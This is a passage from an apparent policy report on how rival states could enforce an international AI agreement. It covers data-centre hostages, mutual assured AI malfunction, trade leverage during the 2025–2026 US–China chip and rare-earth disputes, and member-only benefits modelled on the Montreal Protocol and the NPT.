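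Exposing data centres to attack would have large economic costs even before anyone destroyed them. The same commenter guessed that announcing Plan A, including the move to Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing, would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as full dismantling would.

### Sabotage without consent

MACD resembles an earlier idea, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They expect a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI to sabotage the attempt, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or physically damaging data centres. If every state expected such a response, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke each level of attack,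 build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

| | ABM Treaty | MACD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is exposed | Cities | New data centres, chip factories and robots | Any threatening AI project |
| Source of the exposure | It existed already, and the treaty preserved it | Governments create it by agreement | Rivals' spies, hackers and weapons |
| What brings the penalty | A nuclear attack | A breach or the collapse of the deal | An attempt to gain dominance |
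| What the enforcer risks | Its own cities | Its own new data centres | Retaliation or war |

Under MAIM, states threaten data centres that their rivals have not handed over as hostages. That could make the threat easier to carry out, because a state that quietly sabotages one training run may keep all its own data centres, whereas a state that carries out its threat under MACD expects to lose its new ones. But an attack on a data centre inside the United States or China would be an attack on the country itself, which MACD would avoid by using foreign sites. The target has also not agreed to stay vulnerable, so it can move its project underground, improve its security or spread the work over many sites.

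Sabotage is also hard to use as a clear signal. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might not notice that its rival had attacked, or might blame its rival for a software fault. Announcing the attack would remove that doubt but invite retaliation.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder to see than the MAIM proposal assumes. Inspectors under MACD would have access to the sites, the chips and the published research, whereas a state relying on MAIM would have only its intelligence services and whatever its rival chose to show. That state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and the risk of missing one grows if progress depends more on better algorithms than on new facilities.

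In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the broader criticism that the regime depends on several assumptions about why the world would need it and whether it would be enough. Mowshowitz would find the proposal very interesting if those assumptions were true. One of them must be that sabotage can delay a project for long enough. If a government could repair the damage in a few weeks, its rival would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk war.

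### Three or more powers

Third countries put pressure on the ABM arrangement because mutual vulnerability between two countries could not protect either from a third. In 1967, before the treaty, the United States justified a limited missile defence as protection against China. When it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2001, it cited the threat from smaller states that had never joined, not from Russia.

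The difficulty for MACD starts with where to put a third country's data centres. Davidson supposes that Europe has caught up with the leaders. Some European data centres would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States could destroy only some of them and would depend on China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States could not stop them alone.

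Giving every power a switch for every site would solve that problem but make mistakes more likely. Suppose each power has a 5% chance of wrongly starting the destruction during the life of the agreement. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two powers and about 23% with five, which is above the 20% limit for a hostage worth 6. If three powers shared control and any two had to agree, the chance of a mistaken destruction would fall below 1%, as long as their errors were independent. But two powers that cheated together could then block the destruction by refusing to act.

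Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a more favourable view from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. MACD would let any one of two to five actors shut down advanced computing for everyone. Buterin prefers this to a system in which a few actors can switch off other people's computers and exempt their own. The shared loss discourages abuse, but it also discourages justified use, as in Davidson's example of China and the United States.

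Mongolia and Canada would be third parties too. Friedman objects that Plan A treats them as convenient pieces of land, although both have governments and interests of their own. Kyle Corbitt, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the economic benefits were large enough.

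The two locations also differ in how exposed the data centres would be. Canada is a military ally of the United States, so Chinese data centres there would be under the control of the American alliance from the first day. Mongolia is not China's ally, but it has no coast and borders only China and Russia, so the United States could not supply or defend American data centres there without crossing the territory or airspace of one of them. Russia would therefore gain influence over the American sites without placing any of its own assets within a rival's reach.

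## Economic interdependence between rivals

Trade makes rivals vulnerable to each other without any treaty, whereas a government that wants a hostage from its rival has to negotiate for one. Companies create this vulnerability as they pursue profit, and either government can exploit it later. The United States and China did so in 2025, when each withheld goods that the other's industries needed. The threat of losing such goods could support an AI agreement, but only if a government that cheated could not soon replace them.

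### Volume, loss and replacement

The volume of trade is a poor guide to how much it restrains a government. American farmers sold China more than $12 billion of soybeans in 2024. In September 2025, during a tariff dispute, China imported none from the United States and bought from Brazil instead. Gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics, is a tiny part of American imports, but China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on exports of gallium and germanium, another metal used in electronics, would cost the American economy $3.4 billion.

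Suppose trade with a rival is worth V to a government, and other suppliers could replace a share r of that value. The loss from a cut-off is then L = (1 − r)V. If the rival would end the trade on discovering a breach, L deters cheating just as a hostage of the same value does. With T = 10, irreplaceable trade worth 6 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 83% to 50%. If the government could replace half of that trade, the figure is 63%, and if it could replace nine tenths, 78%. Ordinary trade would exist without an agreement, so it gives a government no extra reason to sign, unlike a benefit for members.

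### Europe before 1914

Norman Angell, a British journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that trade and credit had tied Europe's economies together so closely that even the winner of a war would not profit from it. Britain was Germany's largest export market at the time, but the two countries went to war in August 1914. Critics of the idea that trade brings peace have cited the case ever since.

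In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the idea that economic interdependence discourages war, despite the outbreak of World War I. They point out that the most economically connected powers had settled a series of earlier crises without fighting. The war started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, in a less integrated part of Europe, and alliances drew in the others. On this reading, trade did restrain Britain and Germany, but not strongly enough to outweigh their commitments to allies. Leaders under similar pressure might break an AI agreement even if they expected to lose trade.

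Germany also replaced some of what it lost. It had depended on Chile for nitrates, which go into both fertiliser and explosives, and the British navy cut off the supply. By 1915 the chemical company BASF was making large quantities of nitrates from ammonia, which it produced using nitrogen from the air, and German factories kept the army in ammunition until 1918. A British planner studying the trade figures before the war could easily have overestimated the damage a blockade would do.

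### The statistical dispute

Political scientists have tested whether trade reduces conflict by comparing thousands of pairs of countries, year by year. John Oneal and Bruce Russett published an influential study of this kind in 1997, covering 1950 to 1985, and extended it to 1886–1992 in their book *Triangulating Peace* (2001). They counted militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. For each pair, they divided the trade between the two countries by each country's GDP and used the lower figure, on the theory that the less dependent country is freer to start a fight. After allowing for other influences such as distance, alliances and relative power, they found that when the lower figure rose by one standard deviation, the risk of a dispute fell by about 43%, for example from 3% a year to about 1.7%.

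Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1996, using data for 1870 to 1938. She found that low to moderate interdependence reduced disputes, but extensive interdependence, which gives countries more to quarrel about, made them more likely. Neither level had a clear effect on full-scale war.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured trade dependence. Barbieri divided the trade between two countries by each country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett divided it by each country's GDP. Gartzke and Quan Li showed in 2003 that Barbieri's ratio equals Oneal and Russett's divided by the country's openness, which is its total trade as a share of GDP.

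| | GDP | Total trade | Trade with rival | Share of total trade (Barbieri) | Share of GDP (Oneal and Russett) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed economy | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| Open economy | 100 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 8% |

Barbieri's measure rates the closed economy as five times as dependent on its rival as the open one, although the closed economy would lose less if the trade stopped. The GDP measure better reflects what a country would lose, but neither measure accounts for how easily it could find another partner.

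Causation may also run the other way, because countries trade less when they expect to fight each other. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated both effects together in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. In 2010 Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett repeated the analysis with better controls for countries' size and distance, and found that trade did reduce conflict. Because the result depends on such choices, the effect is probably real but modest.

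The study most relevant to AI is *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig. They found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while each country's trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. They argue that a country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. This supports the idea that trade deters conflict less when a country can easily replace its partner.

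These studies counted militarised disputes, not breaches of treaties. Such disputes are public and expensive, whereas a government starting a covert AI project hopes that nobody will notice and that trade will continue. The studies therefore support the idea that trade restrains rivals, but their effect sizes cannot be used to estimate how much it would deter cheating on an AI agreement.

### Why expected trade matters more than present trade

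In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. He argues that leaders care about the trade they expect to have in future. A country that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue, but if it expects its suppliers to cut it off, it has reason to act aggressively while it still has the means. Copeland tests this on great-power crises between 1790 and 1991 and finds that commercial expectations mattered in most of them. In his account, German leaders before 1914 feared that rival empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials.

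Japan in 1941 is the clearest case of an embargo that hurt a rival badly but made war more likely. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, it froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the sales. Japan had at most two years of oil in storage. Its leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies before the reserves ran down, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

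Copeland infers leaders' motives from archives, and a historian who knows that war followed can find gloomy forecasts in almost any of them. German leaders also feared Russia's growing army, which had little to do with trade. But the underlying logic is sound. If a government thinks trade will continue with only probability π when it complies, the threat of losing that trade has a deterrent value of only πL, where L is the loss if trade ends. Halving π weakens deterrence as much as finding substitutes for half the goods.

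A threat to cut off trade deters a breach only if keeping the agreement reliably prevents the cutoff. Using the same threat for other purposes undermines this. If the United States might also withhold chips over tariffs, Taiwan or espionage, or after a change of president, China cannot protect its supply by keeping an AI agreement.

### How a central position becomes a weapon

Angell imagined a web of trade in which everyone depended on everyone else. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, describe a more lopsided pattern in which economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, since each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can then coerce the states that rely on it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which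 an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

Farrell and Newman identify two ways a state can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they call the "panopticon effect", or deny others access, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based network through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. A state also needs domestic institutions that let it use its position. The United States could collect enormous amounts of information through the internet, their second case, but had much less legal means to shut others out.

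When a country uses its control of an economic hub as a weapon, it gives others a reason to leave that hub. Russia began building its own payment-messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians had discussed cutting it off from SWIFT. After China reportedly held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan spent more than a decade reducing China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. Finding alternatives can therefore be slow even for a rich and determined country, but every new threat strengthens the case for continuing.

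### Who depends on whom in AI

The AI supply chain has several hubs, and the United States and China each control or influence some of them.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Who depends on them | Chances of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | China, less each year | Huawei's best chips roughly match Nvidia's H200 |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), using American parts | All makers of the most advanced chips | Chinese factories get by with older machines, at higher cost |
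| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | American designers above all | TSMC is building factories in Arizona; China is expanding its own |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Both countries | Chinese producers are behind |
| Rare earths and gallium | China | The United States and its allies | New mines and refineries take years |

China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. The United States is strongest later in the supply chain. It hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*. They also note that the bottlenecks in critical minerals lie outside the democratic world.

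American influence over lithography and fabrication is less direct. Washington needs Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation, or rules that apply American law to foreign goods made with American technology. The United States also depends on TSMC. A war over Taiwan would stop its supply of the best chips, so this dependence gives China some leverage.

A central position in the supply chain can also help inspectors. They could use sales records from chip makers and from cloud companies, which can see how much computing their customers rent. If China makes its own chips in its own factories, outsiders lose that information and the power to stop deliveries.

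### Chips against rare earths

The United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much American technology in 2019 and began restricting sales of advanced chips to all of China in 2022. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on chip-making equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need. China responded the same month by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

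The conflict widened in April 2025, when President Trump raised tariffs steeply and China required export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. The United States also stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier controls. By May a shortage of magnets had forced Ford to close a factory in Chicago for a week. The United States then withheld chip-design software, and restored it in early July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. Later that month it let H20 sales resume. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the chips as part of the bargain over magnets.

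In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls and claimed authority over some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year and later suspended the gallium ban, while the United States suspended its new ownership rule and lowered tariffs. China's licensing system from April stayed in place.

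In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). This time Beijing held up the sales because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 it considered letting them buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 200,000 would have added roughly a tenth to the compute China had at the end of 2025.

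Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the purchases as temporary relief for Chinese developers short of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 6 November, hundreds of thousands more were sitting in Hong Kong without import permits, according to the Russian report *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (CNews, 2026).

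### The truce in late 2026

On 9 November China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). A week later the United States tested the truce with a new rule aimed at Chinese companies, which had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule would require any data centre in the world to obtain an American licence before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing (CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026)).

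Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes. The stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around existing controls, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

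China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Nvidia announced on 17 November that it would stop selling H200 chips in China. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and left the chip dispute unresolved, but their governments had made progress on ordinary trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a joint Board of Trade had first met on 13 November and that earlier summits had produced a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts.

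On 23 November Nvidia reinstated Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, after Trump intervened. Members of Congress responded by pressing for the Chip Security Act, a bill against the diversion of exported chips to China (China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026)). The next day Beijing extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban. It could easily have retaliated, without announcing any new restriction, by letting the pause lapse on 27 November.

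### Restraint or leverage

Both governments showed restraint in using trade weapons during these events. In October 2025 each could have done the other serious harm, and both stepped back after seeing how the other would respond. China held back again in November 2026, eight days after a rule that it said violated the truce. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch".

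China has other reasons to be patient. Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said that Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions within the American government and saw Trump as its best hope of limiting further controls (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)). The rule has also done little damage so far. It takes effect 90 days after its announcement (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)), in mid-February 2027, about five weeks after the truce is due to expire. Beijing can decide in January whether to renew its pauses, before the rule takes effect.

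The same record also shows bargaining. Each government imposed a restriction, learned what the other side would concede to have it removed, and traded its removal for that concession. China used its rare-earth controls to gain access to chips and design software, and the United States used its own controls to gain access to magnets. This bargaining is compatible with restraint, because the leverage that won concessions also made escalation damaging.

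Neither government limited its AI development in return for any of this. The September summit advanced trade arrangements but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The truce is evidence that two rivals can deter each other from cutting off supplies, but only weak evidence that the fear of losing supplies would stop either from training a forbidden model, since nobody has made supplies conditional on their not training one.

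### Whether to withhold chips or keep selling them

American policymakers disagree about which policy gives the United States more power over China's AI programme. Supporters of export controls want to keep Chinese developers short of compute. Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), and people would not risk smuggling chips that buyers could easily replace. Controls could also leave more time to respond to a Chinese breach, because in Gan's model a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up.

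Export controls weaken deterrence, however, because a supplier that has already stopped selling has nothing left to withhold if its customer breaks an agreement. It can still offer to resume sales as a reward for joining, but China would value that reward less each year as its own chips improved.

Huang argues that Nvidia should keep selling chips in China. By his account, the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the American export controls. The investment firm Bernstein, cited by ABC News, estimated Nvidia's share at 40% in 2025 and forecast about 8% for 2026, with Huawei at about 50%. In Huang's view, the controls gave Huawei its customers, and continued sales would have kept Chinese developers tied to Nvidia's software, which makes switching to another company's chips expensive.

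The fall in Nvidia's share is weak evidence for that argument, because China began subsidising its chip industry years before 2019. The United States also cannot preserve China's dependence on American chips by itself. When it allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted them. Chinese companies wanted more than twice as many chips as their government was considering allowing, so they felt the loss of American chips more than the officials who would decide whether to keep an AI agreement. Losing those chips would therefore deter Beijing from cheating only to the extent that it cares about the needs of companies such as ByteDance.

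Selling chips gives the buyer an asset that keeps working after relations end. Renting out chips gives the supplier more control, because a foreign data centre can cut off a customer the same day and can see roughly how much computing it uses. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Straits Times, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, with another 7% from smuggling. Refusing most licences under the November rule would slow Chinese developers now, but Washington would give up the form of dependence it could use fastest against a breach. Granting many licences while keeping the power to revoke them would preserve that leverage, but Chinese companies would get more compute in the meantime.

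The better policy depends partly on whether an AI agreement is likely. Without an agreement, selling compute mostly helps a rival's AI programme. Dependence on that compute could help enforce an agreement, but only if Beijing accepted the dependence, and China's recent import policy suggests it would accept little.

### Whether a cut-off could hurt soon enough

If inspectors found a covert Chinese project and the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands stopped supplying China with chips and equipment the same day, the project would still have all its existing chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that data-centre companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, so between a sixth and a third of them would normally be due for replacement within a year. Most would still work. Even if a third of the chips failed, research would slow by only about 18% in Gan's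 model.

A cut-off would mainly stop the project from growing. In Gan's main example, freezing a follower's compute on the day it starts cheating would delay its catching up by at most about one month if the cheating starts in month 24, and by up to five months if it starts at the beginning of the pause. Both figures assume that the cheating is detected immediately and that China makes no chips of its own, so the real delays would be shorter.

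China could restrict mineral exports to hinder a covert American project, but this leverage would have similar limits. Rare-earth shortages would slow the construction of data centres, whose disk drives and cooling fans contain magnets, but would not shut down existing ones. Chip makers also need only small quantities of many materials, so they can stockpile them easily. After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency and required members to hold emergency reserves, a precedent that Just Security recommends adapting to AI. Reserves protect a country from coercion, but they also make it less risky for that country to violate an agreement.

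Replacing Chinese supplies permanently takes longer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. A large new magnet factory was due to open in 2028. Until such plants are running, a Chinese cut-off lasting more than a few months would do serious damage to American industry, but the damage would probably come too late to counter a fast breach.

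A wider embargo would do more economic harm, but even severe sanctions can take years to change a government's behaviour. In 2022 Western governments froze about half of Russia's foreign reserves within days of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia's economy shrank by less than 2% that year, partly because China and India bought its oil, and the war continued. A government that believed it was close to a decisive lead in AI would have an even stronger reason to hold out, since gaining that lead might let it end the embargo on its own terms.

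The detection formula used so far assumes that a timely discovery returns both sides to an open race. If a trade cut-off were the only response and could not stop the breach, the cheater would still receive T and would lose only L. Complying would then be the better choice only if

L ≥ (T − C) / q.

With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and a 32% chance of detection, the loss would have to be at least 2.2, which is more than the entire gain from cooperating instead of racing. With T = 10 and certain detection, the loss would have to be 7.5, so trade worth 6 would not be enough. An embargo could add to the threat of restarting a race but could not replace it.

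Dependence would constrain a cheater faster if chips stopped working without regular permission from abroad, as some proposed locking devices would ensure. Those chips would be designed so that foreigners could shut them off, and Beijing has been reluctant to import even ordinary Nvidia chips. Trade penalties are better suited to slow breaches, such as building an undeclared chip factory. The factory would take years to finish and need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals throughout, so an embargo could delay it long before it produced enough chips to matter.

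## Benefits reserved for members

A government that already depends on its rival's goods may fear losing them, and an agreement can give it something else to lose. A benefit that only members receive deters cheating as effectively as a hostage of the same value, and it also gives governments a reason to join.

A benefit deters cheating only while a member still expects to receive more of it. Suppose members receive a benefit worth 6 in equal parts over ten years. With T = 10, deterring cheating requires a 50% chance of detection at the start. After eight years, only 1.2 of the benefit remains, and the required chance has risen to 74%. If the supplier hands over the full 6 on the first day, the required chance is 83% throughout, the same as with no benefit.

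The supplier must also be able to cut off one member without cutting off the rest. A lower risk of losing control of AI cannot be withheld from one member, because cheaters benefit from it as much as members that comply. A member that can supply the benefit itself, for instance by making its own chips, has little to fear from expulsion.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, along with other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each country could have left the work to the others, since countries benefit from the ozone layer whether or not they give up CFCs. Still, participation grew from 24 countries to every member of the United Nations, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by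 2010.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to a ban on trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products that contain them. Members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough, and it was believable because members would have gained by carrying it out. The ban would have stopped CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty and supplying members from there.

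A simplified example with 101 identical countries shows how joining could become self-enforcing. Giving up CFCs costs each country 20, and losing trade with any one other country costs 1. A country that joins loses trade with the outsiders, while one that stays out loses trade with the members. If 40 of the other 100 have joined, joining costs 80 (20 for giving up CFCs and 60 in lost trade) and staying out costs only 40. If 70 have joined, joining costs 50 and staying out costs 70. The tipping point is 60, so every country prefers to join once more than 60 others have, and to stay out if fewer have.

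The difficulty is reaching the tipping point. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) explains that the Montreal Protocol did so by requiring a minimum level of participation, taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. The paper also cites research by Wagner, who found that early ratifications caused other countries to follow.

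Trade pressure alone might not have persuaded poorer countries to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. India joined in 1992. By July 2007 contributions had reached $2.27 billion.

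Barrett considers the starting conditions unusually favourable. Ozone depletion harmed every country, substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements. AI developers would have no comparable replacement to sell if frontier AI were halted.

Some companies still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, and a year later others traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFC-11 in the air, but a covert AI project emits nothing that would reveal it as reliably.

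### Certification as a condition of trade

An AI agreement could restrict trade in a similar way. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. Members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them AI chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares the proposed organisation to the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The organisation would check how governments regulate their companies, whereas an agency modelled on the IAEA would monitor the companies and data centres directly.

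MIRI proposes import bans on AI services from countries outside its halt agreement, partly so that less careful foreign companies cannot undercut members' companies. The Montreal Protocol's drafters planned a similar import ban on products made using CFCs, even those that contained none, but experts found this impracticable. By analogy, members could block a foreign AI service, but they could hardly identify every car or medicine that an uncertified AI had helped to design.

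Outsiders may also retaliate, and Barrett and Dannenberg show that when they can, a trade penalty is more likely to leave countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if a good outcome exists, countries may fail to coordinate on it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, groups voted on whether to link trade to cooperation on a shared problem. Groups tried the link less often when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when a single vote could create it, but they succeeded in coordinating more often and did better overall.

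For AI, this is a reason to have a trade ban take effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it. If either stayed out, it could retaliate with its own restrictions, as China did with gallium. Other members would also find it far easier to refuse a certificate to a small country than to withdraw one from the United States or China, whose breaches would matter most.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

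The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet proposals offered the others almost nothing in return, and many objected to permanent second-class status. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the superpowers then revised the text. Article IV now commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. In return, the non-nuclear members accept IAEA inspections.

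The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. Stafford and Trager note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Civilian nuclear help doesn't fully explain this gap, since many of those 40 countries rely on American protection.

Researchers disagree about how closely the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) tied access to nuclear technology to giving up nuclear weapons. Dane Swango argues that when the United States signed, it was not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that the link became tighter after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, after promising to use both peacefully. Most major suppliers then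 required recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, which persuaded some states to join the NPT. In 2008, however, the suppliers made an exception for India, which still had not joined, so the benefit was no longer reserved for members.

Civilian nuclear help can bring a country closer to a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite several statistical studies in which states that received such help were more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. One of those studies also found that members of the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither result establishes causation, because governments that want a bomb have a reason to ask for reactors, and those that don't give up little by signing the treaty.

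Some members used civilian nuclear help for military purposes. In 1990 Iraq planned to make a bomb from uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. North Korea's nuclear scientists had trained in the Soviet Union, which also gave the country its first research reactor. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 in the hope of getting Soviet power reactors, which never arrived. In 1994 the United States promised it two power reactors and fuel oil if it stopped producing plutonium. Construction was years behind schedule when that deal collapsed in 2002 over evidence of a secret uranium programme.

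North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had received little civilian nuclear help, so the threat of losing that help could not have restrained it much. The treaty also allowed it to leave on three months' notice and keep everything it had learned.

### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies the same bargain to AI hardware. A new international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI adequately. Members could export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that passed. The agreement would grow out of existing American export controls in four phases: a registry giving each chip its own identity, a record of who is responsible for each chip, security features built into the hardware, and finally a rule that only compliant countries may buy the chips. Reports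 from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, could be enough to start the registry.

Advanced AI chips are harder to copy than nuclear equipment. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive products on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. Reserving these chips for members would also affect few buyers, since they make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

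Belfield argues that chips are also hard to stockpile, because each generation soon falls behind the next, so a country that loses access can't stay at the frontier. This argument is good if the frontier keeps moving, but much weaker under a halt, when nobody else is advancing and old chips remain good enough for a forbidden training run. The threat to withhold new chips would therefore deter cheating most under an agreement such as Plan A, in which permitted capability and compute keep growing.

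The agreement would probably exclude China at first. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at export controls and American fear of espionage. The proposal would at least give China a way to regain access by accepting safeguards, which the current export controls do not. But that offer, like any offer to resume chip sales, loses value as Chinese chips improve.

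Members could instead receive computing time, which is easier to withdraw than chips. MIRI suggests letting them use the coalition's supervised data centres for socially beneficial applications.

### Shared industries in Europe

Partners can also make an industry depend on all of them. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that war between the two countries would become "materially impossible". The European Coal and Steel Community began operating in 1952 with France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as members.

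Ownership of the mines and steelworks did not change, but a High Authority independent of the national governments could fine companies, examine their investment plans and ration supplies in a shortage. French steelmakers gained secure access to German coking coal, and West Germany escaped special controls the Allies had placed on its industry. Secret rearmament would have been difficult because the other members could watch the industry so closely.

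This success is weak evidence of how rivals would behave. Five of the six members had joined NATO in 1949, and West Germany, still partly occupied, followed in 1955. All six feared the Soviet Union, and American troops protected them. Even so, the governments limited the powers they gave the High Authority. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, they refused its request for emergency powers.

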